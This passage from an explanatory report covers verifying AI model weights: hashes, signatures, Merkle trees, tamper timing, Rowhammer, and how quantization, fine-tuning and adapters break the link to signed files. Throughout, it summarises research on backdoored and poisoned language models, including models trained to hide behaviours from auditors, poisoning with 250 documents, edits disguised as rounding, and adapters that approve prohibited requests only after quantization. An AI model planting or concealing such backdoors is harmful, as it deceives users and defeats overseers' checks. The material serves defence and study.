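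Auditors can also question a model more broadly. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some trained not to disclose them, and an AI agent that investigates the models. The agent did better with tools that only send prompts and read answers than with tools that look inside the network. Its success varied greatly with how the models were trained, so good results on one set of hidden behaviours may be a poor guide to results on another.

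### Before and after signing

Detection is difficult because the detectors have to predict what the weights will do. An integrity check only has to establish whether the files match those the developer signed, so it catches any change made to them after signing but misses earlier changes.

In the trillion-parameter example, suppose an employee of the cloud host changes a single weight after delivery. The hash of that 4 GB file no longer matches the manifest, and the host can discover this without knowing what the change does or what the trigger is. The same is true of the cryptographic backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems. If somebody added one to an honest developer's model during delivery, no amount of questioning might reveal it, but the file would still have a different hash. PoisonGPT would also have failed a comparison with EleutherAI's original file. (Some flaws in correctly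 signed weights, though, appear only after a partner compresses them.)

Souly and colleagues' main experiment shows how a backdoor can enter a model long before its weights are signed. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 reliably made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

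Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. This experiment suggests that the number of documents matters more, and anyone can put 250 pages on the public web. Getting them into a particular developer's training data may be harder. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

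If the developer in the example trained on such documents without noticing, it would sign the backdoored weights. The cloud host, the agency and the evaluator would all receive the backdoor, and every hash and signature would be correct. Comparing their copies wouldn't help, because the copies would be identical. The same would happen if an insider altered the final checkpoint before the developer signed it. The partners would have to rely on their own tests and on whatever evidence the developer could give them about how it made the model.

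## How do hashes and signatures detect a changed file?

A recipient can check a 1 TB model without a second copy by comparing the hash of each file with the hash of the original. The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte (256-bit) hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) alterations to find one that keeps the same hash, which is far more than any computer could try.

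A hash alone doesn't show where a file came from. If the recipient downloads the hash from the same server as the file, an attacker who controls the server can replace both. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the manifest. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different manifest.

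### Signing and checking a bundle

The main standard for signing AI models is Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing, or OMS. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format, which works for models of any type and size.

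If the developer of the trillion-parameter model uses OMS, the signing tool hashes each of the 250 weight files and the few dozen small ones, then writes every file's path and hash into a manifest. At roughly 100 bytes per entry, the manifest is about 30 kB. The developer signs the manifest, and the tool saves the result as a separate file, usually named `model.sig`, which is distributed with the bundle. Signing doesn't change the model's own files.

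A partner who receives the bundle runs the same tool. According to the documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool first checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. If any file doesn't match, the whole bundle fails the check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a small language model from IBM. After signing the model, the author deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, which failed even though the weights hadn't changed.

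The developer could instead sign each file separately, but an attacker could then combine genuine files from different releases. Version 1.1's weights might arrive with version 1.0's chat template, each with a valid signature. Packing everything into one signed archive would prevent that, but a recipient would have to download the whole archive to check any of it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a signed manifest because it ties the files together and lets recipients check only the ones they use. Checking only some files is useful when a repository offers the same weights in several formats.

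The signature file has three layers, one inside another:

- The innermost layer is a statement in a format called in-toto. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines it as a list of "subjects", each with a name and a digest (another word for a hash), followed by a "predicate" that says something about them. In OMS, the subjects are the files in the bundle. The predicate could later hold other signed claims, such as the model's score on a benchmark.
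- The middle layer, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, puts the statement and the signature in one file so that they can't become separated.
- The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what the recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

The outer layer has the same structure whichever kind of key the developer uses, so partners can use one tool for models from many developers.

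### Whose key is it?

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved the manifest. The recipient still has to know who that is, and developers can establish this in three main ways.

With a long-lived key, the developer generates a key pair once and gives each partner the public key, perhaps in person. This needs no third party and works on an isolated network. But the developer must protect the private key for years and contact every partner if it replaces the key.

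A company certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to the developer. Partners only need to trust the authority, so the developer can change keys without visiting them all. The authority may be a commercial one or the developer's own.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, doesn't use a long-lived key. To sign a model, a person or automated job logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so partners can still verify it years later. The project recommends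 this method as the default.

| Method | What the recipient must trust | What a thief can do | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The developer's public key | Sign until every recipient rejects the key | A few partners, isolated networks |
| Company certificate | The certificate authority | Sign until the certificate expires, or the authority revokes it and recipients find out | Many customers of one company |
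| Sigstore | Sigstore's authority and log, and the login provider | Sign while the stolen login works, leaving a record each time | Public releases, automated pipelines |

Anyone with a Google account, including an attacker, can create a valid Sigstore signature. Checking the signature therefore gives little protection against tampering unless the recipient specifies whose signature to accept. IBM tells users of its Granite models to accept only the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, as confirmed by IBM's own login service.

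For the government agency in the example, a company certificate or a long-lived key is probably the better choice. A public log entry doesn't contain the weights, but it could reveal when the developer signed an unannounced model. A developer that wants Sigstore's short-lived certificates without a public log entry can run a private copy of the service.

### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA's NGC catalogue was the first major model hub to offer signatures, and it marks signed models with a badge. NVIDIA tells customers to verify a model by downloading its files, the signature and the company's certificate, then running an open-source verification tool. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's service, so an attacker who controlled it might replace them together. Customers can avoid relying on that service for the certificate by getting it once from another source and keeping it. NVIDIA also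 recommends checking the tool's hash, since a fake tool could approve a tampered model.

IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change. The tool's own listing still classed it as alpha software in October 2025.

The designers hoped that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle would verify signatures when developers upload models, and show the result on each model's page. Signing has made more progress than checking so far. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) found that developers were signing models, but that checking the signatures on the machines that serve users was still manual. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that few releases on open hubs have a signature covering the whole bundle.

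### Merkle trees

A manifest of file hashes shows which of the 250 weight files has changed but not which part of it. To check any part of a file, the recipient has to hash all 4 GB of it. With a Merkle tree, the recipient can check much smaller pieces.

Suppose the developer divides the terabyte into chunks of 4 MB. This gives 250,000 chunks, and the hash of each one is a "leaf" of the tree. The developer then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

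parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one value after the other. The 250,000 leaves produce 125,000 parents, which produce 62,500 and then 31,250. After 18 rounds, a single hash remains, called the root, and the developer signs it. (If a level has an odd number of hashes, the developer adds a dummy one.)

To check one chunk, the recipient hashes it and combines the result with the hash of the neighbouring chunk to get their parent. It repeats this with each parent and its neighbour until it reaches the root. This takes one neighbouring hash at each of the 18 levels, or 18 × 32 = 576 bytes. If the computed root equals the signed root, the chunk is genuine. To pass off a false chunk, an attacker would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

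Without a tree, the recipient would need all 250,000 leaf hashes to check one chunk against the signature. Those hashes total 8 MB, a small addition to a terabyte download. The tree is more useful for a machine that loads only part of a model, or a developer who updates part of one. After changing one chunk, the developer only needs to rehash that chunk and recompute the 18 hashes above it.

A partner worried about tampering should check every chunk. Checking a random sample takes little compute and would catch widespread damage, but it would probably miss a careful edit. If an attacker has changed one chunk, a partner who checks 1,000 at random has a 0.4% chance of finding it, and needs to check 125,000 for an even chance.

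### How long does hashing take?

A modern processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash about 2 GB per second, so one core would take 500 seconds to hash the terabyte. Each step of SHA-256 depends on the previous one, so several cores can't share the work on a single file, but each core can hash a different file. With 32 cores, each 4 GB file takes 2 seconds, and all 250 files take eight rounds, or 16 seconds. The storage would have to supply 64 GB per second to keep up, which is several times what one fast drive can deliver.

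It is often better to hash the files as they arrive than in a separate pass afterwards. A connection of 10 gigabits per second delivers 1.25 GB per second, so a single core can keep up. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass added up to 53% because the machine had to read everything again. The time hashing takes is therefore a weak reason to skip the check on delivery. It matters more for an organisation that wants to check the weights every time it loads them, which may be many times a day.

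Two papers from October 2025 propose moving hashing to the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that loads a model into GPU memory and hashes it there. The GPU divides each layer's weights into 8 kB blocks, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi ran the system on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and compared it with Sigstore's ordinary method on a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. The best version of their Merkle method was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function.

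The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, which ordinary processors run slowly. With SHA-256, the A6000 was at most about 30 times faster than the processor, and an A100, a data-centre GPU, was about 52 times faster. The ordinary method also hashes the model in order from beginning to end, which probably left most of the processor's 64 cores idle. If 32 of them had shared the work, the processor might have roughly matched the A6000. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB, less than 1% of the size of the model in the running example.

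Gan and Ghodsi also tried lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of the blocks instead of arranging them in a tree:

total = h(1 ‖ block 1) + h(2 ‖ block 2) + …

Each number in the total wraps around to zero when it passes a fixed limit. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can add each layer's hash as soon as it is ready. The block numbers are meant to stop an attacker from rearranging the blocks. This method was up to 500 times faster than the same calculation on the CPU.

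A developer who wants partners to use either method has to plan for it. A Merkle root over 8 kB blocks differs from a file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the partner can't compare it with a normal manifest, and the developer must sign the root as well. The hash covers only the weights, so the partner has to check the tokenizer, template and scripts separately. Sentry can also sign on the GPU, but this involves copying the private key into GPU memory. Most developers should probably avoid that, because signing a short list takes almost no time on an ordinary processor.

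Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar design from Intel Labs. They say it reduces the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but publish no measurements to support this. They also expect the GPU to take less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can only apply to weights already in GPU memory. By their figures, the connection from the rest of the computer carries 32 GB per second, so just moving a terabyte across one such link takes about 31 seconds.

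### What a valid signature leaves open

A bundle can pass the signature check and still be the wrong one to run. The most direct way for an attacker to cause this is to steal the developer's private key and sign an altered bundle with it. If the developer uses a bare long-lived key, the thief can also backdate the signature, so even after the developer discovers the theft, partners can't tell forged releases from genuine earlier ones.

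The developer can make the key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device that signs without revealing it, an option the OMS tool supports. Short-lived certificates leave less to steal, although somebody who takes over the developer's login can still sign. Those signatures appear in Sigstore's log, but somebody has to check the log to notice them. Sigstore advises developers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity. The developer also needs a way to tell partners, including the agency on its isolated network, to stop trusting a stolen key.

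An attacker who can get the developer to sign the wrong files may not need the signing key. This happened to TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages, on 11 May 2026. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages through the project's own release process. Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) reports that they used the release job's own login token. The malware therefore came with valid SLSA provenance, a signed record of how a package was built. It spread to other publishers, including the AI company Mistral, whose infected packages also had provenance that looked valid. SANS Internet Storm Center notes that a mistake by the attackers stopped the password-stealing part of the malware from working in the Mistral versions.

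These were software packages, but the same thing could happen to weights. Short-lived certificates would not have helped, because Sigstore issues them to whatever is running in the release process. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. In the running example, the training job could sign the final checkpoint, and a second person could approve the release only if its hashes match those of the checkpoint. This would catch an insider who swapped the files after the first signing, but not a change made during training.

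OMS makes it harder than it should be to reject a replayed release, meaning an older one whose signature is still valid. The signed manifest should carry a version number and an expiry date, but the format did not yet support such extra fields when OpenSSF published it. In the meantime, a partner can pin the digest by writing the exact hash of the release it wants into its own settings. Its software will then reject an older release because the hash is different. The partner must get the new hash from a trusted source each time it updates.

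The check can also miss files that the manifest doesn't list. Some publishers sign only the weights or the packaged software, which leaves the templates and metadata open to editing. *Conjunctive Poisoning* describes an attack that works through these unsigned files, and acknowledges that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack. The partner's tool should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, since an added script could be as dangerous as an altered one. By default, the OMS tool skips files belonging to Git, the system many developers use to track changes. Ordinary model software doesn't load these files, so the risk is small, but partners should keep the list of exceptions short.

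A manifest can't cover files that someone else makes later. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on the original weights doesn't show which quantized copy to accept.

The most common failure may be that nobody runs the check at all. Kliukovkin explains how this happens on KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. The platform can check the signature on a software package before it approves a new server, but the package usually doesn't contain the weights. The server downloads them after approval, from an address whose contents may have changed, so the signature check doesn't cover them.

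Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the part of KServe that downloads the weights, so that the server won't start if they don't match. Blocking startup is important because a warning in a log file is easy to miss. As of July 2026, this was still a proposal. OpenSSF recommends checking a signature on upload to a hub, before deployment and whenever somebody uses the model to make another one.

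### Between the check and the use

A server that checks every file may still load one that was changed after the check. Suppose the cloud host verifies all 250 files on disk at 9:00 and loads them at 9:05. An attacker who can write to the disk has five minutes to replace one. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The simplest way to prevent an attacker from swapping a file between the check and the load is to read it once, then hash and load the same bytes. Spoczynski and Melara's design is meant to prevent such swaps by checking the weights on the GPU that will run them. But in their published sample code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the loader reads the file to hash it and then opens it again to load it, so an attacker could still swap it in between. The host can also make the disk read-only after the check. On KServe, this protects the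 files from the model server but not necessarily from other programs running beside it. If the model server crashes and restarts, it may also reload the files without checking them again.

The weights can also change after loading, because the memory may be vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and reading one row of cells repeatedly and rapidly can make charge leak from the rows beside it. Enough leakage flips a bit, so an attacker can change data without permission to write to it.

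In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor, the RTX A6000. They hammered four banks (sections of memory) and flipped eight bits. One flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The most damaging place to flip a bit is in the exponent of a weight, which sets its scale much as the power of ten does in scientific notation. In the 16-bit format they attacked, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the weights around it.

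The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and the researchers had switched off error correction, an option that repairs single wrong bits. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, but that now looks inadequate for these GPUs. In September 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues reported in *GPUThor* between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier attack. They found they could hammer the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that distract the chip's built-in defence.

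With that many flips, some land close together. Error correction on these GPUs can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three may go undetected. With error correction switched on, the researchers crashed an A6000 about once an hour and also took control of the whole machine. An attacker who controls the machine has easier ways to alter a model than flipping its bits.

For the trillion-parameter model, the danger from Rowhammer is probably limited at present. All the GPUs in these two studies use GDDR6 memory. The largest models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM memory, which neither study attacked, though earlier laboratory tests did flip bits in an older generation of HBM chips. A host can also avoid the problem by giving the model its own GPUs, which a terabyte of weights would need anyway. A sudden 56% loss of accuracy is easy to notice. Planting a hidden backdoor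 would require flipping particular bits, and GPUHammer only demonstrated damage to accuracy.

Malicious software on the server can make more precise changes. The demonstration by Stojaczyk and Tinoco changed a small model's answer about the moon landing without changing the file on disk. The model's code imported a tampered library, which edited the weights in GPU memory after the model had loaded and switched from training mode to answering mode. A perfect check of the files would have passed before and after the attack. A single check of the weights in GPU memory would also have passed if it ran before the edit.

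To catch such an edit, the host would have to hash the weights in memory repeatedly, which may be practical. Gan and Ghodsi say that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash their largest model. If that figure is for SHA-3, their GPU did it in about a tenth of a second, at nearly 90 GB per second. Sixteen GPUs, each working at that speed, would hash the terabyte in less than a second, and an hourly check would use about 0.02% of their time. An attacker could still make a change and reverse it between checks.

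The larger problem is that the checking program runs on the machine it is supposed to check. The library that rewrote the weights in the demonstration ran in the same process as the model, so it could also have changed the code that calculated the hash. To be of much use, the check has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

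## What happens to a signature when the model is compressed or fine-tuned?

A signature covers the exact bytes the developer signed, but many people run a version of the model with different bytes. Suppose the cloud host in the running example quantizes the 1 TB of weights from 8 bits to 4 because they take up too much GPU memory. The new files total about 500 GB, and none of their hashes appears in the developer's manifest. A signature check fails, just as it would if an attacker had replaced the model.

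The host can verify the original before converting it, but its customers can't tell whether the 4-bit files are the developer's model in a smaller form or something else. People who download quantized public models from volunteers often can't tell either.

### Why the same conversion can produce different files

The most widely used GGUF formats, called k-quants, divide the weights into blocks of 16 or 32. The software stores a scale and sometimes an offset for each block, and a small whole number, or code, for each weight. A 4-bit code runs from 0 to 15. The model later reconstructs each weight approximately:

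weight ≈ scale × code + offset

In a block with a scale of 0.02 and an offset of zero, a weight of 0.047 is 2.35 times the scale. This rounds to code 2, so the model uses 0.04 instead. All other weights between 0.03 and 0.05 also become 0.04.

The software tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that gives the smallest total error. The person converting the model can also supply an importance matrix, a calibration file made by running the model on sample text, which makes errors on some weights count more than others. A different file can lead to different scales and therefore different codes.

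The choice of scale also depends on how the computer rounds numbers, since it can keep only a limited number of digits. To calculate a × b + c, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both in one step and round once. Which method is used depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into something the processor can run. The two answers may differ only in the last digit, but that can change which scale is chosen. A weight of exactly 0.05 in the block above is on the boundary between codes 2 and 3, so a tiny change in the scale moves it from 0.04 to 0.06.

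Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using llama.cpp, the standard software for GGUF files. With default settings, the two machines produced different files in three of the four formats tested. When they set the compiler never to combine a multiplication and an addition, the files matched in all four formats. This setting raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero.

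### Can anyone repeat the conversion?

If a recipient could repeat the conversion and get the same bytes, it could check the compressed file against the signed original. To find out how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers.

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. For 148 of them, a third party could get the full-precision weights and any calibration file, and lacked only a record of the software and computer that did the conversion. This count is generous because it accepts the parent model's weights when the repository holds a fine-tuned version. Requiring the repository to include its own full-precision file reduces the count to 111. Nineteen of the 198 gave the llama.cpp version in their descriptions,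 but none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the arithmetic setting.

The zero is mostly due to the file format, which has no field for these details. A determined recipient may still be able to repeat the conversions by guessing the missing settings and checking whether the hashes match.

Liu and Tsai tried this on four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. They attempted to recreate two files from each, one at roughly 4 bits and one at 8. Using only what the publisher's descriptions disclosed, they matched one file out of eight. They then added two missing settings:

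- The first was the compiler's arithmetic setting.
- The second was the recipe, meaning the precision used for each part of the network. A file labelled "Q4_K_M" sounds like 4 bits throughout, but this publisher had kept some parts at 32 bits and others at 5, 6 or 8. The researchers read the recipe from the published file itself.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. On arm64, the type in recent Apple computers, five matched. Two of the arm64 failures came from blocks containing only zeros, which the two processors store differently even though the values are the same. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is built on. In the best of the six configurations the researchers tried, 170 of that file's 339 arrays matched.

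The result of seven out of eight shows that the obstacle is usually a few missing settings, which publishers could easily record. The sample is too small and favourable to estimate how many popular files anyone could recreate.

The calibration file is harder to reproduce. For one model, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate it from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. A publisher therefore has to share the calibration file itself, not just a description of how to make it.

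### What does the converter's signature prove?

The cloud host could sign its 4-bit files with its own key. The signature would show customers where the files came from, but not that the host had converted the developer's model faithfully, because a dishonest host could add a backdoor before signing.

To check the conversion, somebody has to repeat it, or at least part of it. The k-quant formats group weights into units of 256, and a verifier could pick some units at random, convert the matching parts of the original and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the units has been altered, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them is about

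1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If one unit in 1,000 is altered, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing the change. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching it.

One unit in 1,000 is a lot of tampering, though. The trillion-parameter model has about 3.9 billion units, so the attacker would have altered 3.9 million of them. Liu and Tsai consider an attacker who has changed 100 of the 27 million units in a 7-billion-parameter model. Detecting this with 95% probability takes about 810,000 checks.

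### Telling tampering from rounding

A verifier who repeats the whole conversion on a different kind of computer may get a slightly different file even if everyone is honest. The verifier might then hope to detect tampering from the size and number of the differences.

Counting the larger changes to weights detects random tampering fairly well. In Liu and Tsai's 4-bit tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching the arithmetic setting changed about 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a weight's 4-bit code by one step moved the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. The count reliably exposed random tampering once it affected 0.02% of the weights. A verifier who didn't know what kind of computer had made the file had to tolerate more variation, and about two million edits could then go unnoticed.

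An attacker who chooses the edits carefully can change the model's behavior much more with far fewer edits. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the numbers in its internal state by a row of weights for that token and adding up the results. Many tiny changes to the row can therefore shift the score a lot if they all push it in the same direction. Liu and Tsai edited a single row and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each edit was small enough to pass for rounding, and all of their statistical tests missed the tampering. The method failed on a third prompt, "two plus two equals", where the answer stayed the same.

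Random spot checks would probably miss this attack too. The edited row's 1,536 numbers fill only six units, so a verifier would have to check about 39% of the file for a 95% chance of including one of them. Comparing hashes would catch the edit immediately, which is a strong argument for making conversions reproducible rather than relying on better statistics.

### Flaws that appear only after compression

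Even an exact match doesn't show that the compressed model is safe. An attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantizes it, even if that person is honest.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* with three models and nine k-quant formats. In one test, they measured how often a scanner found no security flaws in code written by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The original scored 71.5%. Their altered version scored 99.9% at full precision, so a cautious user might have preferred it, but only 20% after 4-bit quantization. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. In another test, the model mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of its answers at full precision and in 87% after quantization.

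Quantization makes this possible because it discards information. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.03 and 0.05 became 0.04, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed file. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that these models can behave differently from one another. Testing one of them therefore reveals little about the compressed file.

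They also built models that translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friend and enemy in the test. After 4-bit quantization, one of them swapped the two 85% of the time. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier, and the translations lost some quality, which a strict test might have detected.

Re-derivation can't catch any of this, because if the developer's signed weights already contain the flaw, an honest conversion reproduces it and everyone who repeats the conversion gets the same hash. For the trillion-parameter model, somebody would have to introduce the flaw before the developer signed the weights, so the main suspects would be insiders or intruders at the developer. The risk is probably greater for people who download fine-tuned models from strangers. But the attack may be hard to reproduce. Liu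 and Tsai ran the public code from *Mind the Gap* on a smaller model and didn't get a working backdoor.

Choosing a format the attacker did not expect helps only sometimes. Dardini and colleagues prepared a translation model for an 8-bit format, in which it swapped "friend" and "enemy" 84% of the time. The rate fell to 46% in one 4-bit format and 5% in two others. But Egashira and colleagues prepared a single model that misbehaved in all nine formats they used.

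Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them is more promising. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, the right amount restored the security of the model's code to its original level. That amount varied by model, though. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters needed ten times as much noise as Llama, and that much made Llama noticeably worse. The noise would also make the conversion impossible to repeat unless the converter recorded exactly what it had added.

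The most dependable defence is to test the compressed version itself. The flaws described in *Mind the Gap* affected a large share of answers and needed no secret phrase, so the tests that the full-precision model passed would have exposed them in the compressed version. (An attacker could presumably add a secret trigger as well, and testing would then be as difficult as it is for ordinary backdoors.) In the running example, the evaluator should test both the 8-bit model and the 4-bit version the cloud host sells, because the 8-bit results don't automatically apply to the 4-bit version.

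### Three ways to vouch for a conversion

The simplest remedy is for the developer to compress the model itself and sign each version. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts Granite models to several GGUF formats, tests them and publishes them. The developer in the example could ask each partner what precision it needs and deliver signed files to match. Partners would then need only the ordinary signature check, and the developer could test the files they will run. This is probably the best choice for private deliveries to a few partners. It is less practical for public models, which people run on all kinds of hardware. One small model in Liu and Tsai's study came in 23 quantized versions.

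The second remedy is to make conversions reproducible, as software developers have done with programs. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when somebody rebuilds them from source. Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest identifying the original weights, recipe, calibration file, software environment, tokenizer and template. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish the result of the comparison in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so one honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false file.

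A tool called ggufpacker already does much of this for the files it makes. A proposal from July 2026 would make llama.cpp use the reproducible arithmetic setting by default, but its maintainers had not adopted it by September.

A larger doubt is whether anyone would rebuild the model. Few recipients seem to run even the much easier signature check, and rebuilding the trillion-parameter model requires a full copy of the original. For a private model, the developer is the natural choice. The cloud host could send it the settings and the hashes of the 4-bit files, and the developer could repeat the conversion on its own machines.

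The third remedy is to run the conversion using confidential computing, in which processors keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator. The processor would sign a statement that an approved program had turned these inputs into this output. Liu and Tsai treat this as a fallback for conversions that others can't repeat exactly, which may include popular methods that run on GPUs. Recipients would have to trust the hardware, and somebody would still have to check that the approved program does what it should.

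*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard for a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to its individual answers. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and has no official standing. The first version appeared in March 2026 and a second in August.

In the first version, the record for a quantized model contains the hashes of the original weights, the new file and the conversion program, along with the largest and average rounding errors for each layer. That version recommends rejecting a model whose errors exceed a set limit.

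This would link a compressed model to its source much better than most publishers do now, but Liu and Tsai identify two gaps. The draft doesn't require a hash of the calibration file. And the hash of the conversion program identifies that program, but someone using another kind of computer can't learn from it how to build an equivalent one.

The error limits would catch clumsy tampering but could miss a careful edit like the one that changed "the opposite of hot". They would probably also miss the attack in *Mind the Gap*, which the draft lists as a threat, because the hidden behaviour fits within normal rounding errors. The largest gap in code security between the full-precision and quantized models in that attack was 88.7 percentage points, which Sharif incorrectly reports as a "success rate" of 88.7%.

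### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so the developer's signature no longer applies to the result. Checking fine-tuning by repeating it is much less practical than doing the same for quantization, because the verifier would need the training data and a lot of computing power, and small differences in GPU arithmetic could build up over thousands of steps. The organisation that fine-tuned the model can sign the new bundle and include the hash of the original in its manifest. The signature makes the organisation accountable for its claim about where the model came from, but doesn't prove the claim. Researchers can sometimes recognise a model's ancestors from its weights. Sharif's draft has a separate record for quantization but none for fine-tuning.

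Many people instead use an adapter, a small file of additional weights that leaves the original ones alone. In the usual kind, called LoRA, a layer that used to compute *Wx* now computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

where *A* and *B* are much smaller than *W*. If *W* is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it has about 16.8 million of them, while a typical *A* and *B* have 131,072 between them, or less than 1% as many. The edit in PoisonGPT had the same form, with the smallest possible *A* and *B*.

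Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves the original model files unchanged, so the developer's signature remains valid. This could give a false sense of security, because the adapter can change the model's behaviour as much as an edit to the weights can. The adapter needs its own signature, and a recipient should pin the hashes of the original model and the adapter together, since neither signature covers the combination.

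Even then, the combination of adapter and original model may behave differently once somebody quantizes the model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built malicious adapters for three tasks: moderating content, judging the mood of financial news and choosing which software function to call. The attacker couldn't change the original model or the way the victim quantized it.

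On the full-precision model, the malicious moderation adapter wrongly approved 7.3% of the prohibited requests the attacker had targeted, the same share as a benign adapter. When the model was quantized, that share rose to between 48% and 94%, depending on the quantization method. The topic of a request was enough to trigger the approval, without a secret phrase.

The attacker didn't need to know the victim's exact settings either. In 4-bit formats from software the researchers hadn't used in training, the adapters gave the attacker's chosen answer in 40% to 78% of targeted cases. At 8 bits, the rate was 12% to 16%. Merging the adapter into the model before quantizing it sometimes almost eliminated the problem and sometimes made no difference.

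In this scenario, everyone except the adapter's author could be honest. The original model has a valid signature, the quantization is faithful, and the adapter arrives exactly as its author published it. Li and colleagues recommend testing the adapter with both the full-precision model and the quantized version the recipient plans to use, then comparing the answers with the correct ones. A moderation test that included the targeted topic would easily reveal a jump from 7% to 48%. But the recipient has to repeat the test after every change to the quantization settings, even if the adapter stays the same.

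## What controls and legal duties apply inside the developer's organisation?

Signatures can't reveal changes made before the developer signs the weights, and they don't prevent theft. The developer needs internal controls to address both problems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in the study where it listed 38 ways to steal weights. Each level should stop most attackers of a matching operational capacity, from hobbyists at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Each level adds to the controls of the one below. The controls range from password rules to background checks, but the table shows only the main rules for storing and accessing the weights.

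| Level | Where the weights may be | Who can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The organisation's own devices, networks and cloud accounts | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of each access |
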